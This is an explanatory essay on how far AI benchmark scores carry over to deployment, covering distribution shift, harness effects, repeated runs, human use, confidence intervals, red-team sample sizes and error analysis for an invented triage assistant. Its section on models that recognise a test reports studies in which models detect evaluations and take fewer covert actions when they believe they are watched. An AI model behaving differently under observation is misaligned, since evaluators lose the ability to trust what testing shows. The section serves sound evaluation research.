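Some of what a benchmark measures can stay the same when the site changes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set to find out whether years of reuse had made the original unreliable. Like the original builders, they collected photographs from Flickr, using ones uploaded at around the same time as the original images. They gave crowd workers the original instructions and recorded how many workers picked each photograph as an example of its label. They then chose 10,000 new images that workers had picked about as often as the old ones.

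Every model did worse on the new images. The best one on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and sampling error could explain only about one point of that. The order of the models hardly changed. The relation between the scores was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is evidence against the theory that researchers had overfitted the old test. If they had, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they were developed after the test had been reused more, but they lost slightly less than the early ones.

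Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to how they selected images. When they used only the images that workers picked most often, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched set. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels. Selection alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range among the neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and others with similar accuracy.

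Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching of the two image sets was slightly off. Few workers rated each image, so some images looked easier than they were because the workers who happened to see them were generous. Matching on these noisy estimates of difficulty made the new set harder than the old one. After correcting for this, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

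A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how the order can survive while the level falls. Give each image a difficulty and each model a single skill, *s*. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty in the way they assume, then:

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal distribution that lies below it. Suppose two models score 92% and 84%, and a new test set lowers the number inside Φ by 0.5 for both. Their scores fall to about 82% and 69%. The first model still scores higher, but it no longer meets a 90% accuracy requirement.

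An evaluator cannot use the straight line to predict the new level, because the line is different for every new test set. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the slope was 1.69. To fit the line for a new clinic, the triage developer would need labelled messages from that clinic, and could then test the assistant on them directly.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more datasets. They trained over 3,000 models and ran more than 100,000 tests, comparing accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled accuracy with the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (Φ), a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation for the rebuilt ImageNet. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region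 of the world.

The pattern did not hold for slides of tissue that doctors check for the spread of breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. A single skill per model apparently can't explain this, since a model can be good at recognising tumours, exploiting one hospital's stain, or both, and accuracy at familiar hospitals doesn't distinguish between these cases.

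Later work has found more exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes real datasets where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. On such datasets, a developer who chooses the model with the best score on familiar data will pass over the most robust models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to break the pattern.

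The choice of test sets may also make the line look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular test sets leave out the shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model that relies on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched within shifted test sets and found coherent groups of examples for which the positive correlation doesn't hold. Because they looked for such groups deliberately, the finding doesn't show how often a deployed system will meet one, but it does show that a correlation across the pooled data can fail in parts of it.

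For language models, even the rankings are less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agree better if every model first gets the same training for the task. This helps researchers compare models' potential, but not a service that will use a model without further training. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on some summarisation datasets and 27th on others. Rankings can be more stable on a narrower task. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested models on adding log statements to software and found the same top two in every programming language, though the scores and the order of the lower-ranked models varied.

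Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether four benchmarks of common sense predict success on eight other tasks that should need it. They ran 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and controlled for each model's size, family and scores on unrelated tests. Beyond these controls, the benchmarks improved predictions most for two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether events in a story are physically possible. They also helped predict a third, about what a sentence takes for granted. For three others the result depended on the metric, and the benchmarks predicted the last two poorly. Cleaned-up versions ranked the models in mostly the same order and predicted no better. Some tasks had very few items (one had 31), so the study could easily have missed weaker relationships.

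Both defenders and critics of benchmarks can accept this. If triaging its messages takes the same skills that public benchmarks test, the triage service can reasonably use those benchmarks to choose which models to try, but it can't use them to work out what share of urgent messages the best-performing model will miss.

### The same model in different software

A model's score can change with the harness even when the test cases stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

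With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for the purpose. The harness affected scores more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

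ARC Prize treats the scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. For an assurance report, the relevant harness is the one the customer will run. A company that builds on an interface without those tools has no grounds for expecting 99.9%, and the 62.7% score is of little use to one that has them.

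OpenAI's launch page for Astra claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread beside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparison TNW had also made in its own coverage. Neither score is wrong, but the comparison is misleading because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with the Standard harness and Astra with a different one. OpenAI had already reported in July that enabling two settings tripled its scores on this benchmark, so part of the apparent leap came from the change of harness.

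The triage developer faces a more mundane version of the same problem. If the live software cuts messages off after 500 characters and the test software didn't, the 92% figure was measured on a different system from the one patients will use.

### Running the same test again

Language models can also give different answers to the same input under the same conditions. Suppose two assistants are each 80% accurate. Assistant A always gets the same 80% of messages right, while Assistant B has an 80% chance of getting each message right in each run. A single run would not show the difference, because both would score about 80%. Over five runs, A would get 80% of the messages right in all five runs, but B would get only about 33% (0.8⁵).

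*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this with outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is a task's success rate estimated from repeated runs. A scores 1, because every *p* is either 0 or 1. B's true value is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. With only five runs per task, B's measured score would average about 0.49, because chance makes some of its tasks look more consistent than they are.

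The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had passed checks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults such as failed connections, changed data formats, and asked each model how confident it was.

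Outcome consistency was low for every model. The study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changes and the quality of the models' confidence estimates, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and barely at all on GAIA. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study's limits include the small number of τ-bench tasks and the use of a single agent program on each benchmark. A better program might make the same models more consistent.

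Wording can matter even more for small models. *Position* (2025) tested seven models with at most 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. Performance on a naturally rephrased question differed from the benchmark figure by 10 to 50 percentage points on average, and some pairs of models reversed their order in the ranking.

Princeton researchers point out in their comment to NIST that a developer can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, as A's do. That is true, but B's failures have a simple remedy too. If B's errors are independent from run to run, taking the majority answer of five runs raises its accuracy from 80% to 94%, while A stays at 80%. This works for labelling messages but not for an agent that issues refunds, because the first run has already paid the customer.

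### People using the system

A test of the model alone leaves out the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use any source they liked.

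When the researchers gave the ten situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Participants often left out details that the models needed, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The written descriptions had made the task easier, because somebody had already decided which symptoms to mention. Conversations with simulated patients didn't predict these failures either. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but testing that would require another study with human participants.

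The invented triage assistant was tested on messages from real patients, so this problem affects its inputs less. But nobody has tested how nurses use its labels. If they stop reading messages marked "not urgent", its misses will do more harm than they did in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports evidence that they do, with models taking fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated.

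A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which threatens claims about good behaviour more than claims about accuracy. There is little reason to expect a triage assistant to sort messages more carefully because of such signs. For an agent that could break rules, evaluators should make test cases hard to distinguish from ordinary work, or check its behaviour on real traffic.

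### From a list of differences to a live service

The developer can start by asking nurses, software staff and a few patients how the live service will differ from the test. The table gives some possible answers for the invented assistant.

| Expected difference | What changes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents write about infants | Inputs | Get old messages from a children's clinic and have two nurses label them |
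| More infections in winter | Share of urgent messages | Recalculate the share of flags that are right, then check on last January's messages |
| Same-day replies for patients without insulin | Right answers | Relabel the old test messages under the new rule |
| Live software cuts off long messages | Harness | Rerun the original test through the live software |
| Nurses see the label before the message | People's behaviour | Run a trial, because old messages can't show this |

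External data should come from sites that had no part in building the assistant, and the report should give each site's result separately. An average over the hospitals that tested the Epic model would have been close to the results at few of them. Testing one difference at a time helps the developer find the cause of a drop in accuracy, but the developer should also test likely combinations, such as long messages from parents in January.

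The next step is a silent trial, in which the assistant labels live messages as they arrive, but nobody sees its labels and nurses work as before. This captures whatever the list left out, at no risk to patients. The trial has to last long enough to include enough urgent messages. If the service gets 50 messages a day, collecting 100 urgent ones takes about 20 days if 10% are urgent and about 200 days if 1% are.

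A silent trial can't show how nurses will react to the labels, because nurses don't see them. To find out, the service can introduce the assistant at one clinic while nurses still read every message the same day, and compare urgent patients' waiting times there with those at the other clinics. It should decide beforehand how many missed urgent messages would stop the rollout.

After release, the service can monitor the share of messages the assistant flags. If 10% of messages are urgent and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, that share is 18%. A rise to 26% could mean that urgent messages have doubled to 20% of the inbox and the assistant is working as well as before, or that urgent messages are still at 10% and specificity has dropped to 81%. To find out which, nurses have to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages without seeing the assistant's output. Checking only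 the flagged ones would never reveal an urgent message that the assistant missed.

### When there are no data from deployment

Sometimes an assessor must report before anyone has labelled cases from the intended setting. Several methods try to estimate accuracy there from unlabelled inputs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, when models' accuracy on shifted data plotted against their accuracy on familiar data follows a straight line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an evaluator can use it to estimate the line for accuracy.

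Estimating accuracy from agreement between models is least reliable when the data contain misleading correlations, which is also when the evaluator most needs it. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement then exceeds accuracy, so the estimate is too high. Models that rely on the same shortcut will agree even when they are all wrong. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) adds that existing predictors are often unstable even at ranking datasets by difficulty.

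Success on a similar task is also a poor substitute for testing on the intended one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models predict different columns of the same tables, and found that doing well on some columns was weak evidence that they would do well on others.

A crude bound is safer than these estimates. Suppose the invented assistant is 90% accurate on messages from adults, and the service expects 30% of its future messages to come from parents, about which it knows nothing. If the figure for adults holds, accuracy on the whole inbox will lie between 0.7 × 90% = 63%, if the assistant gets every parent's message wrong, and 93%, if it gets every one right. The truth is probably nowhere near 63%, but the service has no data with which to rule it out. (If it had a score for parents and only the mix was changing, it could reweight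 the two scores.)

The assessor could then write:

> The assistant was 90% accurate on messages from adults at the clinic where we tested it. We had no messages from parents, so we make no claim about its accuracy on them. The service should send messages about children straight to a nurse until it has tested the assistant on them.

The service can act on that conclusion by opening the inbox to adults now and collecting parents' messages in the meantime. If the service could not tell the two kinds of message apart, the evidence would support only a silent trial.

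## Calculating how much the sample can show

Even when the test messages are just like the ones the assistant will handle in use, a different 1,000 messages from the same inbox would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to calculate this variation. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of unseen questions, so his formulas concern generalised accuracy.

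Suppose a model answers a share *a* of *n* independent items correctly. The standard error is the typical distance between that score and the accuracy over the whole population:

standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

The standard error for the invented triage assistant, which scored 92% on 1,000 messages, is about 0.86 percentage points. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 92% ± 1.7 points, or 90.3% to 93.7%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh messages, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many messages.

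### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that the result on one message carries no information about the result on another. But suppose the 1,000 messages came from 200 patients who sent five each. A patient who describes symptoms vaguely once will probably do so again, so the assistant's errors will bunch together. If each patient sent *m* messages, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on two messages from the same patient, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

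design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The interval widens by a factor of √2.2, to about ±2.5 points, and runs from 89.5% to 94.5%. A service that wants the whole interval above 90% would therefore reject the assistant, although it would have accepted it on the first calculation. The 1,000 messages carry as much information as about 455 independent ones. Collecting more from the same 200 patients would help very little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 200 / 0.3, or about 667, independent messages.

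An evaluator can estimate the effect from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how often items in the same group succeed or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the simple one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. Few evaluators seem to make such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing as finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

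Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its school mathematics templates into many similar problems. Across 1,000 draws, one small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which also allows for groups, raised this to 85%.

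Ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu therefore estimated *ρ* from separate data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% on the mathematics problems and 94–95% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. For SWE-bench Verified, *ρ* came from systems that had already taken the test. Coverage was as low as 76% for a score based on 16 attempts at each problem. The triage developer could estimate *ρ* from an earlier version of the assistant, though the value may differ between versions.

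### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation also fails when there are few items or few errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, point out that a model that answers all 20 items correctly gets a standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 items, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. On small samples, intervals from the clustered and paired versions of the formula also contained the true value less often than they should, as did those from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results.

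The drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the formula is at its worst near 0% and 100%, where safety results tend to be. A system that is truly 99% accurate will make no errors on 100 independent items about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and each time the normal interval will wrongly exclude 99%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing it with either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval uses a standard error calculated from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. For a score of 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval comes from treating every accuracy as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. This gave it an advantage in the main simulations, where the true accuracies came from the same even spread. In further simulations with other spreads, Bayesian intervals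 generally still did no worse than normal intervals.

The choice of interval can decide whether a system passes. The triage service requires the whole interval for the share of urgent messages caught to lie above 90%. If the assistant catches 95 of the 100 urgent test messages, it passes with the normal interval, which runs from 90.7% to 99.3%, but fails with the Wilson interval, which runs from 88.8% to 97.8%.

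Miller's advice depends on having many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal formula works with thousands. They disagree with Miller about the default, and their case is stronger because the Wilson interval takes one line of code and nearly matches the normal interval on large samples. For 920 correct answers out of 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 90.2% to 93.5%.

### Comparing two models

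Suppose the assistant's previous version marked 900 of the same 1,000 messages correctly, and assume again that the messages are independent. If the developer analyses the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.86² + 0.95²), or about 1.28 points, and the interval for the new version's 2-point lead runs from −0.5 to +4.5 points.

This wastes information, because messages that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses the difference on each message. Suppose only the new version was right on 40 messages and only the old one on 20. If *d* is the share of messages on which just one was right (6%) and *D* is the lead (2%), then:

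standard error of the lead = √((*d* − *D*²) / *n*)

That gives 0.77 points, and the interval runs from +0.5 to +3.5, so the same test now supports the claim that the new version is better.

Running each item several times can help as well. With *K* answers per item, the variance of a model's score is

(variance between items + variance within items / *K*) / *n*

The first term reflects how much items differ in difficulty, and the second how much the model's answers vary on the same item. Running the model more times on each item shrinks only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the second term is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance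 at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's answers over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation unless the model will run that way in use. At that setting, a model may always correctly answer a true-or-false question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it previously got right 40% of the time. When this happens, variation within items becomes variation between them, which extra runs can't reduce. The average score may also change.

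### Choosing the number of items

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Miller adapts the usual formula for planning experiments. To detect a lead of *δ* with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *v* / *δ*²

items, where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single item. In his example *v* is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point lead takes 969 questions.

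For the two triage versions, *v* is about 0.06. Detecting a 2-point lead takes about 1,200 messages, and detecting a 1-point lead takes about 4,700. With the 1,000 messages it has, the developer would detect a true 1-point lead only about a quarter of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the versions are equally good. Only an observed lead of 1.5 points or more would count as significant, so whenever the test detected a true 1-point lead, the observed lead would be at least 50% too large. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, a 2020 study found that standard-sized language-processing test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

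### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. With 20 such independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the *k* p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/*k* and the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, declaring differences significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.) The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. Both procedures work only if the evaluator counts every comparison, including the uninteresting ones. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*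 (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to a list of primary tests and labels the rest exploratory, which is a sensible compromise if the evaluator fixes the list beforehand.

A correction that guards against false alarms also makes real harm harder to detect. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, responses fell below a safety minimum in 6 of 72 cases with the study's adaptation method and in 1 of 72 without it. Holm's correction raised the p-value from 0.116 to 0.579. *PresenceBench* rightly does not claim that the method causes harm, but the result does not show that the method is safe either, because the interval for the increase in failures runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to release such a system should look at the upper end of that interval and collect more cases.

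The triage service requires the assistant to pass three tests, one on urgent messages, one on other messages and one against the duty nurse. It doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because the assistant must pass all three and passing one by chance isn't enough. The correction matters when passing any one of several tests would be enough.

### NIST's two estimates and its mixed models

The formula with *K* answers per item also explains how NIST AI 800-3 estimates its two accuracies. The items are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so only variation within items adds uncertainty, while generalised accuracy also includes variation between items. Suppose the invented assistant labels each of the 1,000 messages five times. It is always right on 880, always wrong on 40, and right half the time on the other 80. Both estimates are 92%, but the interval is about ±0.4 points for benchmark accuracy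 and ±1.5 for generalised accuracy. NIST notes that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also propose generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, *p* is the chance that a given model answers a given item correctly, and

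log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* + *u*

where *s* is the model's skill and *u* is the item's easiness. The analyst assumes that *u* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* across the population, and estimates *s* and *σ* from the results. Generalised accuracy is then the average of *p* over that distribution. For example, a model with *s* = 3 gets an item of average difficulty right 95% of the time. If *σ* = 2, its generalised accuracy is only about 87%, because it loses more on hard items than it gains on easy ones.

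Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in many languages. NIST reports that the mixed models' estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

The method also estimates each item's difficulty and separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The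 models were more consistent across runs on each table question but varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would gain more from extra questions on the table task and from extra runs on the validity task.

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The simple version assumes that an item that is harder for one model is harder for all of them, and that difficulty is normally distributed. A benchmark made up of very easy and very hard items would violate the second assumption. NIST says the statistical models offer some ways to check such assumptions. The choice of analysis can matter a lot. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, and one difference in correctness had a p-value of 0.046 in a paired test and below 0.001 in a mixed model. The study attributes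 this to the mixed model's greater power, which may be right. But the mixed model lets the reviewed papers differ only in overall difficulty, so if the gap between two reviewers also varies from paper to paper, the smaller p-value overstates the evidence. An assurance report should say so if its conclusion holds only under the mixed model.

### When no failures occur

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

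*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 520 clean results, it gives a bound of about 0.58%, compared with 0.57% from the exact formula. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean results. The 3 applies to 95% confidence and changes with the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many documents in a collection match a search, uses 90% confidence, so the 3 becomes 2.303.

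One failure in 520 tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.91%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 473 tests if one of them fails. The evaluator has to choose the number of tests in advance, because the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence if they keep testing after each failure until it looks acceptable.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards *n*. If the assistant marks all three of the invented heart-attack messages urgent, its true miss rate for heart attacks could still be as high as 63% by the exact formula. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes 299 such messages, all marked urgent. At three per thousand, the service would have to collect about 100,000 messages to find that many.

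*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the sample sizes needed for several kinds of claim. It is a preprint by Bandana Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company and acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The table gives the number of clean, independent results that each claim needs.

| Claim | 1% failure rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
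|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift 2-fold towards half this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds shift 10-fold towards half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift 100-fold towards half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last three rows compare two hypotheses, such as a model failure rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. A clean result is more probable under the lower rate, and it should shift someone's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. Kaur derives the necessary shift from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts from even odds, the shift must be 100-fold.

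These numbers depend on using half the rate as the alternative. If the alternative is a model that never fails, a 10-fold shift at 1% takes 230 clean results instead of 458. Whichever alternative is used, each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many tests. The eight public test suites that the preprint examines have between 250 and 2,100 items, enough for most of these claims at 1% but for none of them at 0.01%. For failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean results would not shift the odds 2-fold, and she concludes that safety claims about such failures must rest on other evidence.

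Showing that one model fails less often than another is even harder. Detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test with 80% power.

The bounds in the table hold only if the trials are independent, and red-team trials rarely are. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 3.4 and the bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If an expert sends 100 probes, each based on the model's last reply, they together count as one trial of that procedure.

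Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent either. In its report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic counted 4 of 328 prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a set refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many were harmful. As Kaur points out in a preprint, readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

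*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of responses even at temperature 0, and argues that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk in use. This holds for individual prompts, since one that fails 5% of the time will pass a single test 95% of the time, but one answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate across prompts.

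To judge whether a bound is low enough, the evaluator can multiply it by the expected number of uses. At the invented service's 50 messages a day, a failure rate of 0.57% would mean about 105 failures a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes such projections and shows how much they depend on what counts as a failure. In its tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%, so the ratio between the two models' failure rates changes with the definition of failure.

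### Errors that more items don't reduce

All these formulas measure the error from random sampling and assume that nothing else is wrong with the test. If something else is wrong, a larger sample can make the developer more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose leaked messages raise the assistant's score from 91% to 92%. With 1,000 messages, the interval is 90.3% to 93.7%, which still contains the true figure of 91%. With 10,000 messages and the same share leaked, the interval narrows to between 91.5% and 92.5% and excludes the true figure.

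A shortcut doesn't affect the interval at all. The three-letter program has the same score as the assistant, so it gets the same interval.

The spread of the scores doesn't reveal errors caused by a difference between the test and actual use. Qiu found that choosing SWE-bench repositories with equal probability, regardless of their size, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. For rare failures, the error can be much larger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a model that fails only on a kind of input that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of its use. Such a model could pass 520 or even 520,000 tests and still fail constantly in use.

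Scoring errors cause a similar problem. If an automated judge misses one failure in five, 520 clean verdicts count as only about 416 clean results, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 0.72%. Measuring this miss rate requires testing the judge on responses known to be harmful.

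## Analysing the errors

A score counts every error the same. The invented triage assistant made 80 errors on its 1,000 test messages: it missed 20 of the 100 urgent messages and raised false alarms on 60 of the other 900. It caught 80% of urgent messages, well short of the 90% the developer claimed. Its overall accuracy was 92%, but marking nothing urgent would have scored 90%. Somebody has to read the messages to find out which patients it missed and whether their messages were labelled correctly.

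In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for analysing the errors of AI systems in health care. CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI, already includes an analysis of errors among the items to report. They count any inaccurate output as an error, and also any correct output that clearly came from a flawed process, because it suggests that errors will follow. A single missed message may be a fluke, but more will follow if it reflects a failure mode, which is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions.

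### Choosing what to read

The evaluator should keep every output, along with the exact input the model received, the label, the score and the settings. For an agent, this means the whole transcript, including tool use. If the developer of the triage assistant had recorded only "right" or "wrong" for each message, nobody could later tell a blank reply from a bad judgement.

A nurse can read 80 errors in a day or so. If there were 8,000, a random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate each error type's share to within about 7 percentage points. It would also have an 87% chance of including at least one example of a type that makes up 1% of the errors. The sample has to be random because people who pick examples themselves tend to pick the interesting ones.

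An evaluator needs the correctly handled cases to interpret the errors, so Liu and colleagues understate their value in saying that they can also be helpful. If 30% of the missed messages mention pain, the evaluator can't tell whether pain is linked to the errors without checking what share of the other messages mention it. Some of the successes may also be errors that the scoring failed to catch.

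### Adjudicating blind

Two nurses should then judge each selected message independently, without seeing the original label or the assistant's answer. The developer should shuffle errors and successes together, because nurses who know they are reviewing the assistant's errors may look for excuses for it or for further faults. A third nurse can settle disagreements.

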